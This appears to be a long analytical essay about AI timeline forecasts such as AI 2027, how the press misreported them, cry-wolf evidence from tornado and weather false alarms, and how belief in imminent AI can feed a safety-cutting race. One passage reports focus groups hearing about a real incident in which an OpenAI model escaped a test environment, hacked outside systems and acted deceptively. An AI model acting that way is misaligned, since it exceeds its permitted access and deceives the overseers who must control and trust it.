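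Many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction. In December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model with later dates, and news coverage in January made the misunderstanding more obvious. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity", and Inc ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027".

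AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in articles about the group's forecasts. Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Several also attributed the default dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though they came from Lifland's assumptions.

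The same post gives both men's past medians for AI that matches top human experts at almost everything:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers exaggerated a real delay. In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Over the longer period, though, Lifland's median had moved earlier by 25 years, and that shift made no comparable headlines.

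In April 2026 AI Futures Project changed its dates again, bringing both medians forward by about a year and a half, largely because AI had improved at coding faster than the group expected. In August Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. By November they thought, based on METR's figures, that one important measure, the speed-up in AI progress caused by AI itself, was five months ahead of the scenario. The top of their new 35% to 65% range implies a median before 2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's was when they published *AI 2027*.

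Someone who dismissed the scenario in January because its forecast had been "delayed" would have been reacting to a real change, but that change had reversed by the end of the year. Forecasters should revise their predictions when the evidence changes, but frequent revisions can look like excuses to people who see only the headlines.

"AI 2027" is partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because it put the year in its title and the median forecasts in a footnote. One critic who also worries about AI risk thought the title traded credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. But a vaguer title would probably have reached fewer people, and if AI does take over its own development in 2027, the attention will have been very valuable.

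### Gary Marcus's charge

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, thinks warnings that AGI is near have already done harm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its developers free publicity instead. By saying that language models would soon change the world, they helped AI companies grow and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. Marcus also fears that nobody will listen when true AGI arrives.

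The claim about publicity is hard to assess. Warnings may well have helped AI companies attract attention and investment, but the companies also had products that people wanted. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Its customers presumably cared more about finished software than about warnings. The effect on governments is more plausible, since officials have to act on what they think AI will become.

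Marcus's case also depends on the short dates being badly wrong. In a passage from summer 2025, he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", and listed things that language models couldn't do reliably, such as telling the time or following the rules of chess. He saw no evidence that the models could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work. AI has since advanced much faster than the passage suggested, so the passage is a poor basis for calling the forecasters discredited. Marcus might still be right that the forecasters will look discredited if progress stalls. He also thinks even 10 to 20 years is not long to prepare, so he disputes the dates and the hype more than the need for safety work.

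### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

In mid-2025 Valentine, a writer who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, suggested that people worried about AI agree on a date to check whether they had gone wrong. If the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today", they should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment automatically if its price falls too far.

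Valentine wanted the date fixed in advance because he expected people to explain away a miss by saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. A friend of his compared the mood to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a sound seems to rise forever without getting any higher. Valentine suspected that some of the fear came from private distress rather than from evidence about AI, though he admitted this would be hard to disprove.

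Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that 2028 was the wrong year. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. He estimated that the test made no sense for about 80% of the predictions on record, because the people who made them did not expect anything terrible to have happened by 2028. Another participant suggested 2032 or 2034, because the rapid growth in computing power for AI would probably have slowed by then and a lack of results would be more informative.

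Valentine replied, "I honestly didn't know that." Almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years. He had spent over a decade among these people and thought they expected AI by 2028, so it is understandable if newspaper readers think so too. Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. He expected many people to believe that the field had confidently predicted such timelines, and expected "social conflict" to follow.

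Habryka was right about the year, but moving the checkpoint to 2034 doesn't remove Valentine's worry, because people could move it again then. It would be better for each forecaster to write down now what they expect to see by each of several dates, and how much they would change their mind if they didn't see it. Several people in the discussion also pointed out that there is no reason to hold all of one's doubts until a single date.

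The proposal's trigger is vague as well. AI already feels quite different from how it did in mid-2025, so 2028 could pass without transformative AI and still not feel "basically like" the day Valentine wrote. Both sides could then believe they had been right.

### The warnings at the end of 2026

So far, Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear has not come true. The mood turned for a while, and *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's introduction to interviews for an MIT Technology Review series on correcting AI hype, called it "a weird time to be an AI doomer". But in November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

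Politicians don't seem embarrassed by the subject either. Nextgov reported that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his election-night victory speech to attack "the titans of Silicon Valley" for building bunkers for themselves while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. He evidently expected voters to take the warning seriously.

According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), campaign groups that favour AI safety did well in the November midterms and the AI industry's groups did poorly, but AI did not decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group's results may partly reflect which candidates it happened to back.

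*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes campaigns about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Extinction was not the candidates' main subject. This fits the part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario in which people who worry about AI's everyday harms are the first to look right. His advice, which looks better now than it did in 2023, was that people worried about extinction should avoid antagonising this group and work with it on shared aims, such as outside evaluation of AI systems and legal liability for developers.

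Public attention to AI may also have grown less than the news suggests. In their August review, Lifland and colleagues said the biggest error in *AI 2027* was predicting that AI would rise in a particular public survey, which it had not. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before.

As of late 2026, there is little evidence of what happens after a missed date, because the best-known dates haven't passed. The warnings have kept their credibility largely because AI has advanced quickly, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was worried about what would happen if it didn't. If progress stalls in 2027, advocates could lose more credibility than he feared in 2023, because more people have now heard a specific year and more politicians have repeated the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher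 in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the default. He says it is not a good plan to assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback if it takes longer. This applies to publicity campaigns as well as research programmes.

A successful warning could damage credibility too. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored only two digits for the year. When the new year passed without disaster, many people decided that the fear had been silly. Kokotajlo's group has asked AI companies to pause. If they do, 2028 will arrive without superintelligence, and many people will say the group's forecast failed, even though it only described what would happen without a deliberate slowdown.

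### Ranges and track records

The simplest protection is to give a range. Ord suggests that a sensible policymaker might sum up Kokotajlo's spring forecast by saying that nobody knows when it will happen, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one-in-five chance it falls outside even that range. This loses some detail but gives a much better idea of the forecast than "four years" does. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly wanted advocates to say that dangerous AI is quite likely more than a decade away, but that nobody can rule out its coming sooner and that preparations will take a long time.

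A range draws somewhat less attention than a single date, and it is harder to check. Someone who says that AI will arrive between one and 25 years from now can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices, and listeners have good reason to distrust predictions that nothing could disprove. Ó hÉigeartaigh's wording would not have been proved wrong in 2028, but it would not have earned him much credit either.

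Forecasters can deal with this by adding smaller predictions that come due sooner. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their non-numerical predictions were on schedule. They later raised the 65% to about 75% as more data came in. If the 65% pace had continued, the scenario would have gone from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

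The August review also recorded outright misses. The scenario predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and give computing power a very high priority, which apparently hadn't happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would have better security than Anthropic or OpenAI seemed to have. Outsiders can judge the scenario more reliably by these misses than by whether the year in its title has passed.

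However, the authors chose the measures and graded their own predictions. They got about 65% by averaging the predictions by category, but averaging them individually would have given 75%. Grading by someone with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* came closer to this by scoring a wider group. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 had also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, so the scores are some evidence about their timelines. But two people can agree about next year's benchmark results and disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, because one thinks the benchmarks measure the wrong things. To settle that disagreement, forecasters would also need to predict things closer to what they are warning about, such as how much of an AI company's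 research its AI can do without human help.

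## What studies of false alarms and early-date messages show

Nobody has yet measured how people respond to AI warnings after a famous predicted date has passed, but researchers have studied other warnings, especially those about severe weather. When people respond less to warnings because earlier ones proved false, researchers call it a *cry-wolf effect*. In a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments that threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Breznitz found that every false alarm made the warnings less believable.

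Outside the laboratory, much of the best evidence comes from tornadoes. The US National Weather Service issues a warning for a particular area and period, and advises most people there to take shelter immediately. If no tornado touches down in that area during that period, the warning counts as a false alarm. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that turn out to be false:

$$\text{false-alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct warnings}}$$

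*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings nationally were false alarms over a five-year period. Forecasters could lower that share by waiting until they were surer, but they would then miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take shelter.

### Tornado deaths and trust in forecasters

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that false alarms may increase deaths and injuries. They analysed US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas differ) in an area's false-alarm ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect held when they calculated the ratio over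 different areas and periods.

They also found that false alarms and the amount of advance warning had effects of about the same size. This suggested that the Weather Service couldn't save lives simply by warning more readily, because extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

However, the study counted casualties and did not observe who took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression did not account for, such as how well houses withstand wind.

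Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, looked for the loss of trust that might connect false alarms to deaths. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate tended to trust the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves if a warning came. By comparing the answers with records of past warnings and tornadoes, the researchers also found that people's views of the system's accuracy partly reflected what they had experienced.

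This fits the cry-wolf story well, but the warning in the survey was hypothetical. It is also hard to tell which attitude came first, since someone who already distrusts the government may assume its tornado warnings are inaccurate.

### What people did after real warnings

Trainor's team asked people what they had just done during real weather events, rather than what they would do in response to hypothetical warnings. Between 2008 and 2010, it completed 804 telephone interviews after 17 events, most of which had produced tornadoes. It then compared people's actions with their county's false-alarm ratio over about three years.

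People took less action in counties with more false alarms. The team's regression implies that if one county's false-alarm ratio is 10 percentage points higher than another's, people there have about 18% lower odds of doing anything to protect themselves, their family or their property, and nearly 40% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Having no family emergency plan also lowered the odds of doing anything, by more than half.

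People hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. When interviewers asked how common they were locally, on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% of people answered 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of their areas. In the regressions, a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, and those perceptions didn't predict how people acted.

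If people ignore warnings because false alarms have destroyed their trust, we would expect them to know that false alarms are common. Perhaps people get used to staying put without keeping count of the false alarms. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from other counties in some unmeasured way.

Trainor and colleagues urge great caution about the result. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, and 31% of participants were over 65, compared with 13% of people in the counties surveyed. Most participants had also recently experienced a real tornado nearby, which may have made false alarms seem rarer.

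Their interviews also showed that people mean different things by a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed or weakened. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of these people thought forecasters had lied. People's definitions did not predict whether they took protective action. But the difference could matter more for AI, where many listeners already suspect that companies exaggerate to attract investors.

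Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no drop in protective action. They ran four surveys with a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people protected themselves. As in the earlier interviews, people thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

More surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

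Neither of these two studies is clearly more reliable. Lim's team surveyed five times as many people, but only in one region, while Trainor's team asked about warnings from the previous few weeks. Older research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect. False alarms probably do reduce people's response in some places, but much less than in the fable. The tornado studies found nothing like the earlier made-up example, in which about two-thirds of the neighbours had stopped coming after twenty false alarms. Nautilus reports that in the southeastern surveys, people in areas with many false alarms still sought shelter at some of the highest rates.

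### False alarms in experiments

In experiments, researchers can decide at random who gets false alarms, which avoids the problem that counties differ in many ways. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. Not salting carried a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing and cost nothing otherwise. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

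A computer program advised some of the 388 volunteers to apply salt at that 20% threshold, and others to apply it at 10%, 30% or 40%. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
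| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that people who saw the advice chose what it recommended no more often than volunteers who never saw it.

Even though the program gave the best possible advice at the 20% threshold, 64% of its warnings were false. This supports Grace's point that a sensible warning will often not come true. It also shows why such warnings are hard to follow, since people keep paying for salt they turn out not to need.

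Volunteers trusted the program more when it gave fewer false alarms, but they followed its advice most at the two middle thresholds. Those at the 40% threshold said they trusted the program at least as much as any other group did, but its advice had no effect on their choices, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. The researchers concluded that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and that lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference.

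Telling volunteers the chance of freezing along with the advice helped more. They made better decisions and followed the advice more often. This is some support for giving probabilities in AI forecasts too, although people can learn what a 30% chance of frost means over a few weeks of winter and can't get that kind of practice with forecasts of superintelligence.

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) describe a newer online experiment with members of the British public. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants received 500 points, saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather and said how much they would pay for full protection. A forecast of 60% or more came with a warning.

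For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, another got forecasts with too many false alarms, and a third got forecasts that missed too many extreme seasons. By design, about 57% of the warnings in the false-alarm group were false, compared with 28% in the accurate group.

People who had seen many false alarms paid less for protection when they got a warning. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so this is stronger evidence than the tornado surveys that false alarms cause a cry-wolf effect. But the effect was small compared with that of the probability in the forecast. Even after many false alarms, people paid more for protection when the forecast gave a higher chance of extreme weather.

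People who had received forecasts that missed extreme seasons paid more for protection, whether or not they got a warning. They had learned not to rely on reassuring forecasts. People could learn the same lesson from smaller AI accidents that nobody predicted, but not from a catastrophe that leaves them no chance to apply it.

The timing of mistakes may also matter. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who saw large forecast errors early on continued to distrust the forecasts after they improved. If the same is true of AI forecasts, a wrong date in someone's first well-known forecast could damage trust more than the same mistake after years of good ones.

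### Expired predictions of climate catastrophe

Predictions of climate catastrophe resemble AI forecasts more than tornado warnings do, since they concern the whole world and often give a year. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 dated predictions of this kind, and 48 of the dates had passed. They argued that repeated failed predictions damage the credibility of later warnings, but did not measure whether trust fell.

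Their count measures how many predictions failed, but not how many people heard them, remembered them or changed their minds. Most people have probably heard of only a few of the 48. But a critic can put the whole list in one article, and readers may then blame all climate scientists for predictions most of them never made. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to survey people before and after a well-known date passes, or show the list to some people and not others.

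### What an early date achieves

Naming an early year might be worth some later loss of trust if it won a lot of support for AI policy. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether the date affects support, using a sample of 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that got no date. They asked how worried people were about losing jobs to automation and whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

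Forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about jobs or more supportive of the policies than forecasts with later dates did. Reading any of the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment on average, but didn't change what people wanted the government to do.

Only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, UC Merced. The researchers suggested that people may have found that forecast more believable. The release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the published result.

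The experiment can rule out large effects better than small ones. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is nearly 6 percentage points. An early date could therefore have raised support for a policy by two or three points without the researchers detecting it. That might be enough to matter in a close vote, but it would be a small benefit from a prediction that could prove wrong within two years.

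A more serious limitation is that participants read about jobs, not extinction. Someone who isn't worried about losing their job in 2030 might react very differently to the possibility of dying in 2030. Participants also read only one short passage, in March 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now. A year of news coverage could have a larger effect.

The experiment also showed the forecast to all participants, whereas outside an experiment, a specific year may help mainly by getting people to read the warning at all, as it probably did for *AI 2027*. The people whom early dates influence most may be officials, donors and researchers choosing what to work on next, and a survey of the general public provides little evidence about them.

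In psychology, *construal level theory* holds that people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things concretely, which is one reason to expect nearer dates to work better. Menon and Zhang drew on this theory, but the evidence for it may be weak. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports attempts to replicate 20 published studies of the theory with larger samples and 6,513 people in total. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. This makes Menon and Zhang's result less surprising, though it doesn't prove that early dates never persuade anyone.

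### Messages about harms people can picture

Campaigners have also tested which dangers to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages were about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

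Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were the worst or second-worst for most groups. They did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth out of six.

This kind of test shows which messages people prefer but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. Even if all 18 were persuasive, one theme would still have to come last. The researchers wanted messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't check whether anyone did. In their focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw job losses as a political problem, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

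The test also did not compare early dates with late ones. A message about extinction can do badly because people find extinction implausible, whatever date it gives.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, gives an example of how an implausible danger can become believable. The firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In the first round, participants heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about catastrophic AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

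Before the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a restricted test environment, hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious found that the account made the future dangers much more believable.

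The firm gives no sample size or measure of the change, and it altered other parts of the script between rounds. It also openly compared AI risk to science fiction the second time, which may have helped. Still, the result makes sense, because a past incident is harder to dismiss than a prediction by Musk, which listeners can see as self-interested. An account of a past incident also can't turn out to be wrong when 2028 arrives.

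In the first round, participants supported the six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to shut AI down in a crisis. Campaigners who want such laws may therefore not need to convince the public that superintelligence is near. An early date may be more useful in arguing for policies that make little sense without one, such as stopping AI development immediately.

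### How much of this applies to AI

Tornado warnings are frequent and local, and people soon find out whether they were right. AI forecasts are few, often vague, and may take decades to resolve. Some of these differences suggest that wrong AI forecasts will do less damage than false tornado warnings. People may hear only a few AI forecasts that give a year, so they have fewer chances to get into the habit of ignoring them. A vague forecast is also less likely to turn out clearly wrong.

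Other differences, though, suggest that a missed AI date could damage trust more than a false tornado warning does. The Weather Service has no official way of telling people that a warning was false, which may be one reason people underestimate how often this happens. Newspapers and critics will publicize a missed AI date. People who live near tornadoes also see some warnings come true, and each correct one can restore trust. Nobody can build a record of correctly predicting AI takeovers, so AI forecasters have to earn trust with smaller predictions.

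Spending an hour in the basement after a tornado warning is also a small sacrifice, even if three warnings in four are false. Pausing AI development for a year would be a far greater one, and governments might not agree to a second pause if they thought the first had been unnecessary.

Lim, the lead researcher on the southeastern surveys, told Nautilus that people who are used to tornado warnings may be a poor guide to how others would respond to an unprecedented dam failure. A false alarm in Carnation, Washington, a town below a large dam, gives some idea of the difference. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off a siren and a recorded message saying the dam had failed. The message told residents to evacuate immediately, and some thought they were about to die.

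Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably a mistake. But the head of the local senior centre thought the false alarms had left the centre better prepared. People were similarly divided after Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. At least one survey respondent said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others planned to be better prepared next time.

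Carnation's situation may resemble AI more than tornado country's does, because the danger is enormous, nobody there has experienced it, and evacuating takes real effort. But Carnation's false alarms came from faulty equipment, not from forecasters who gave a reasonable probability for something that then didn't happen, so residents had good reason to think the next alarm would also be a malfunction.

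Researchers could test this more directly by following up with the participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment. In March 2024, some of them read that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, and those losses have not appeared. In 2027, researchers could ask whether these people trust AI forecasts less than participants whose passage gave the date as 2030 or 2060. Many of them, though, will probably have forgotten a short passage they read three years earlier.

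## How the belief that AI is near feeds a race

People who believe AI is near may race to build it, and so build it sooner. A forecast that was too early when it was made can then become less wrong because people believed it. This differs from people losing trust in AI forecasters after a missed date, which doesn't change when AI arrives.

### From a forecast to a race

Suppose a well-known researcher announces that transformative AI is three years away and that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. Investors who believe this put money into AI companies. Engineers leave their jobs to start new AI companies, and officials start to treat AI as a matter of national security.

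Each company now has more rivals, less time and more to lose by coming second. A six-month safety review takes up a quarter of a two-year race but only a fortieth of a twenty-year one, so a manager who expects AI soon sees it as a much bigger delay. If the manager shortens the review, rivals who hear about it have a reason to shorten theirs, and AI then arrives sooner and with less testing.

Any of these links can fail. A manager who thinks AI might kill everyone could lengthen the review instead. Ordinary commercial competition also explains a lot of the hurry, since companies would rush to beat a rival's coding tool even if nobody had forecast superintelligence.

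In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) argues that excitement about AGI encourages "faith-based investment strategies" in data centres. To people who believe AGI can solve every other scientific problem, building it is the only problem that matters, and almost any price seems worth paying. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in US data centres will total $3 trillion by 2029, and adds that defence contractors benefit from the fear that China or Russia will reach superintelligence first.

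Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, which is hard to defend after the past year. But investors and contractors have these incentives no matter when AI arrives. Lindsay's other worry, which applies specifically to long timelines, is that a sudden retreat from AI could set off a financial crisis if the promised returns don't come.

### When beliefs change the arrival date

The leverage wager treats the probability of each arrival date as fixed. If an action feeds a race, it changes those probabilities. The chance that things go well is then

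$$P(\text{good outcome}) = \sum_t p(t \mid a)\,g(a,t)$$

where $p(t \mid a)$ is the probability that AI arrives at date $t$ if someone takes action $a$, and $g(a,t)$ is the chance of a good outcome if it does.

The earlier example used made-up chances of 20% for the short world and 60% for the long one. Suppose things go well in 70% of short worlds and 90% of long ones. A publicity campaign then persuades people that AI is near, and the extra investment moves 5 percentage points of probability from the long world to the short one. This lowers the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 1 percentage point. The short world is now 25% likely, so to make up for this, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a good outcome in that world by 4 percentage points.

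A race alone probably can't move AI's arrival from 2040 to 2028, but a shift of a year or two is more plausible. Someone who thinks AI would be safer if it came early, perhaps because they trust today's leading developers more than later ones, would count that shift as a benefit. But for anyone who thinks the world needs more time, this is an unusually bad way for urgency to backfire. It is also hard to notice, because if AI arrived early, the people who had helped to speed it up would seem to have been right.

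### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

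The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so if the winner chose 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers then looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. There are *n* teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*.

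Suppose a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount. Each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

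If this value exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. A larger *µ* raises *s*, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Knowledge makes things worse. When teams know their own capability, the weaker ones take risks to catch up. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, so a close second place is dangerous. With *µ* = 2, the researchers' formulas give these chances of disaster:

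| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The pattern has exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win. When *µ* and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

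The belief that AI is near and decisive could affect all three of these factors. It draws in more teams, and it raises enmity by making a rival's victory look like a catastrophe. It may also come with knowledge of how to build AI. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now have a much better idea of both, and they can see from public tests roughly how far each one is behind the leader. Openness about progress, which some people want so that outsiders can oversee companies, could therefore also make the race more dangerous.

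But the model doesn't include an arrival date. Its scores determine only which team finishes first, so in the model a race in 2028 is exactly as dangerous as one in 2048 with the same teams. We need a further argument, such as the point about the six-month review, to conclude that an early date makes teams less careful. The model also assumes that teams choose their safety level only once, safety research never improves, and no government can step in. It is therefore a better argument against adding rivals and hostility than against early forecasts.

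In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI as a race for strategic advantage is risky even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation and open discussion harder. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that made collaboration easier.

### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and superintelligence before the end of the decade. He wrote that superintelligence would give the United States or China "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that America had to lead because "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He took the dangers of AI seriously, and thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to deal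 with them. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same ideas.

One critic replied that Aschenbrenner's essay helped to create the race it claimed to describe. Something comes to count as a national security threat partly because influential people persuade others to treat it as one. The critic argued that once officials believe their country's survival depends on getting superintelligence first, they will race even without a real competitor, and that slowing down later will be harder than Aschenbrenner assumed.

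The critic counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". This matters because of what Nathan Sears found when he studied ten historical attempts to get governments to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity. The attempts tended to fail when governments saw the danger as a contest between nations instead. They were more successful with the hole in the ozone layer and, to some extent, with biological weapons.

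Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected specifically to the predicted date of AGI. Leaders who think a struggle for survival will be settled within a few years can justify almost any measure, such as nationalising AI companies or shutting out foreign researchers. If AGI is ten years further off, these measures are unnecessary, and they get in the way of the research and trust-building that the extra time would allow. Kannegieter's technical reasons for expecting a delay have aged badly, especially the claim that language models can't reason. But the argument against desperate measures still holds for anyone who thinks AI might arrive late.

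It is hard to tell how much the essay influenced policy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says only that the essay has "reportedly" been influential in US policy circles. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title.

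The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner having influenced the commission, but its job is to look for threats from China, and it might well have recommended this without him. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also saying that democracies needed to develop AGI before authoritarian states did. Aschenbrenner probably gave officials a vivid version of an argument they were hearing from several people. Showing that he changed a decision would require testimony from the officials who made it.

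### The case for racing and the case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing to build AGI. They say the argument for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or will race. Short timelines matter to this argument because many people would care less about getting AGI first if it were decades away.

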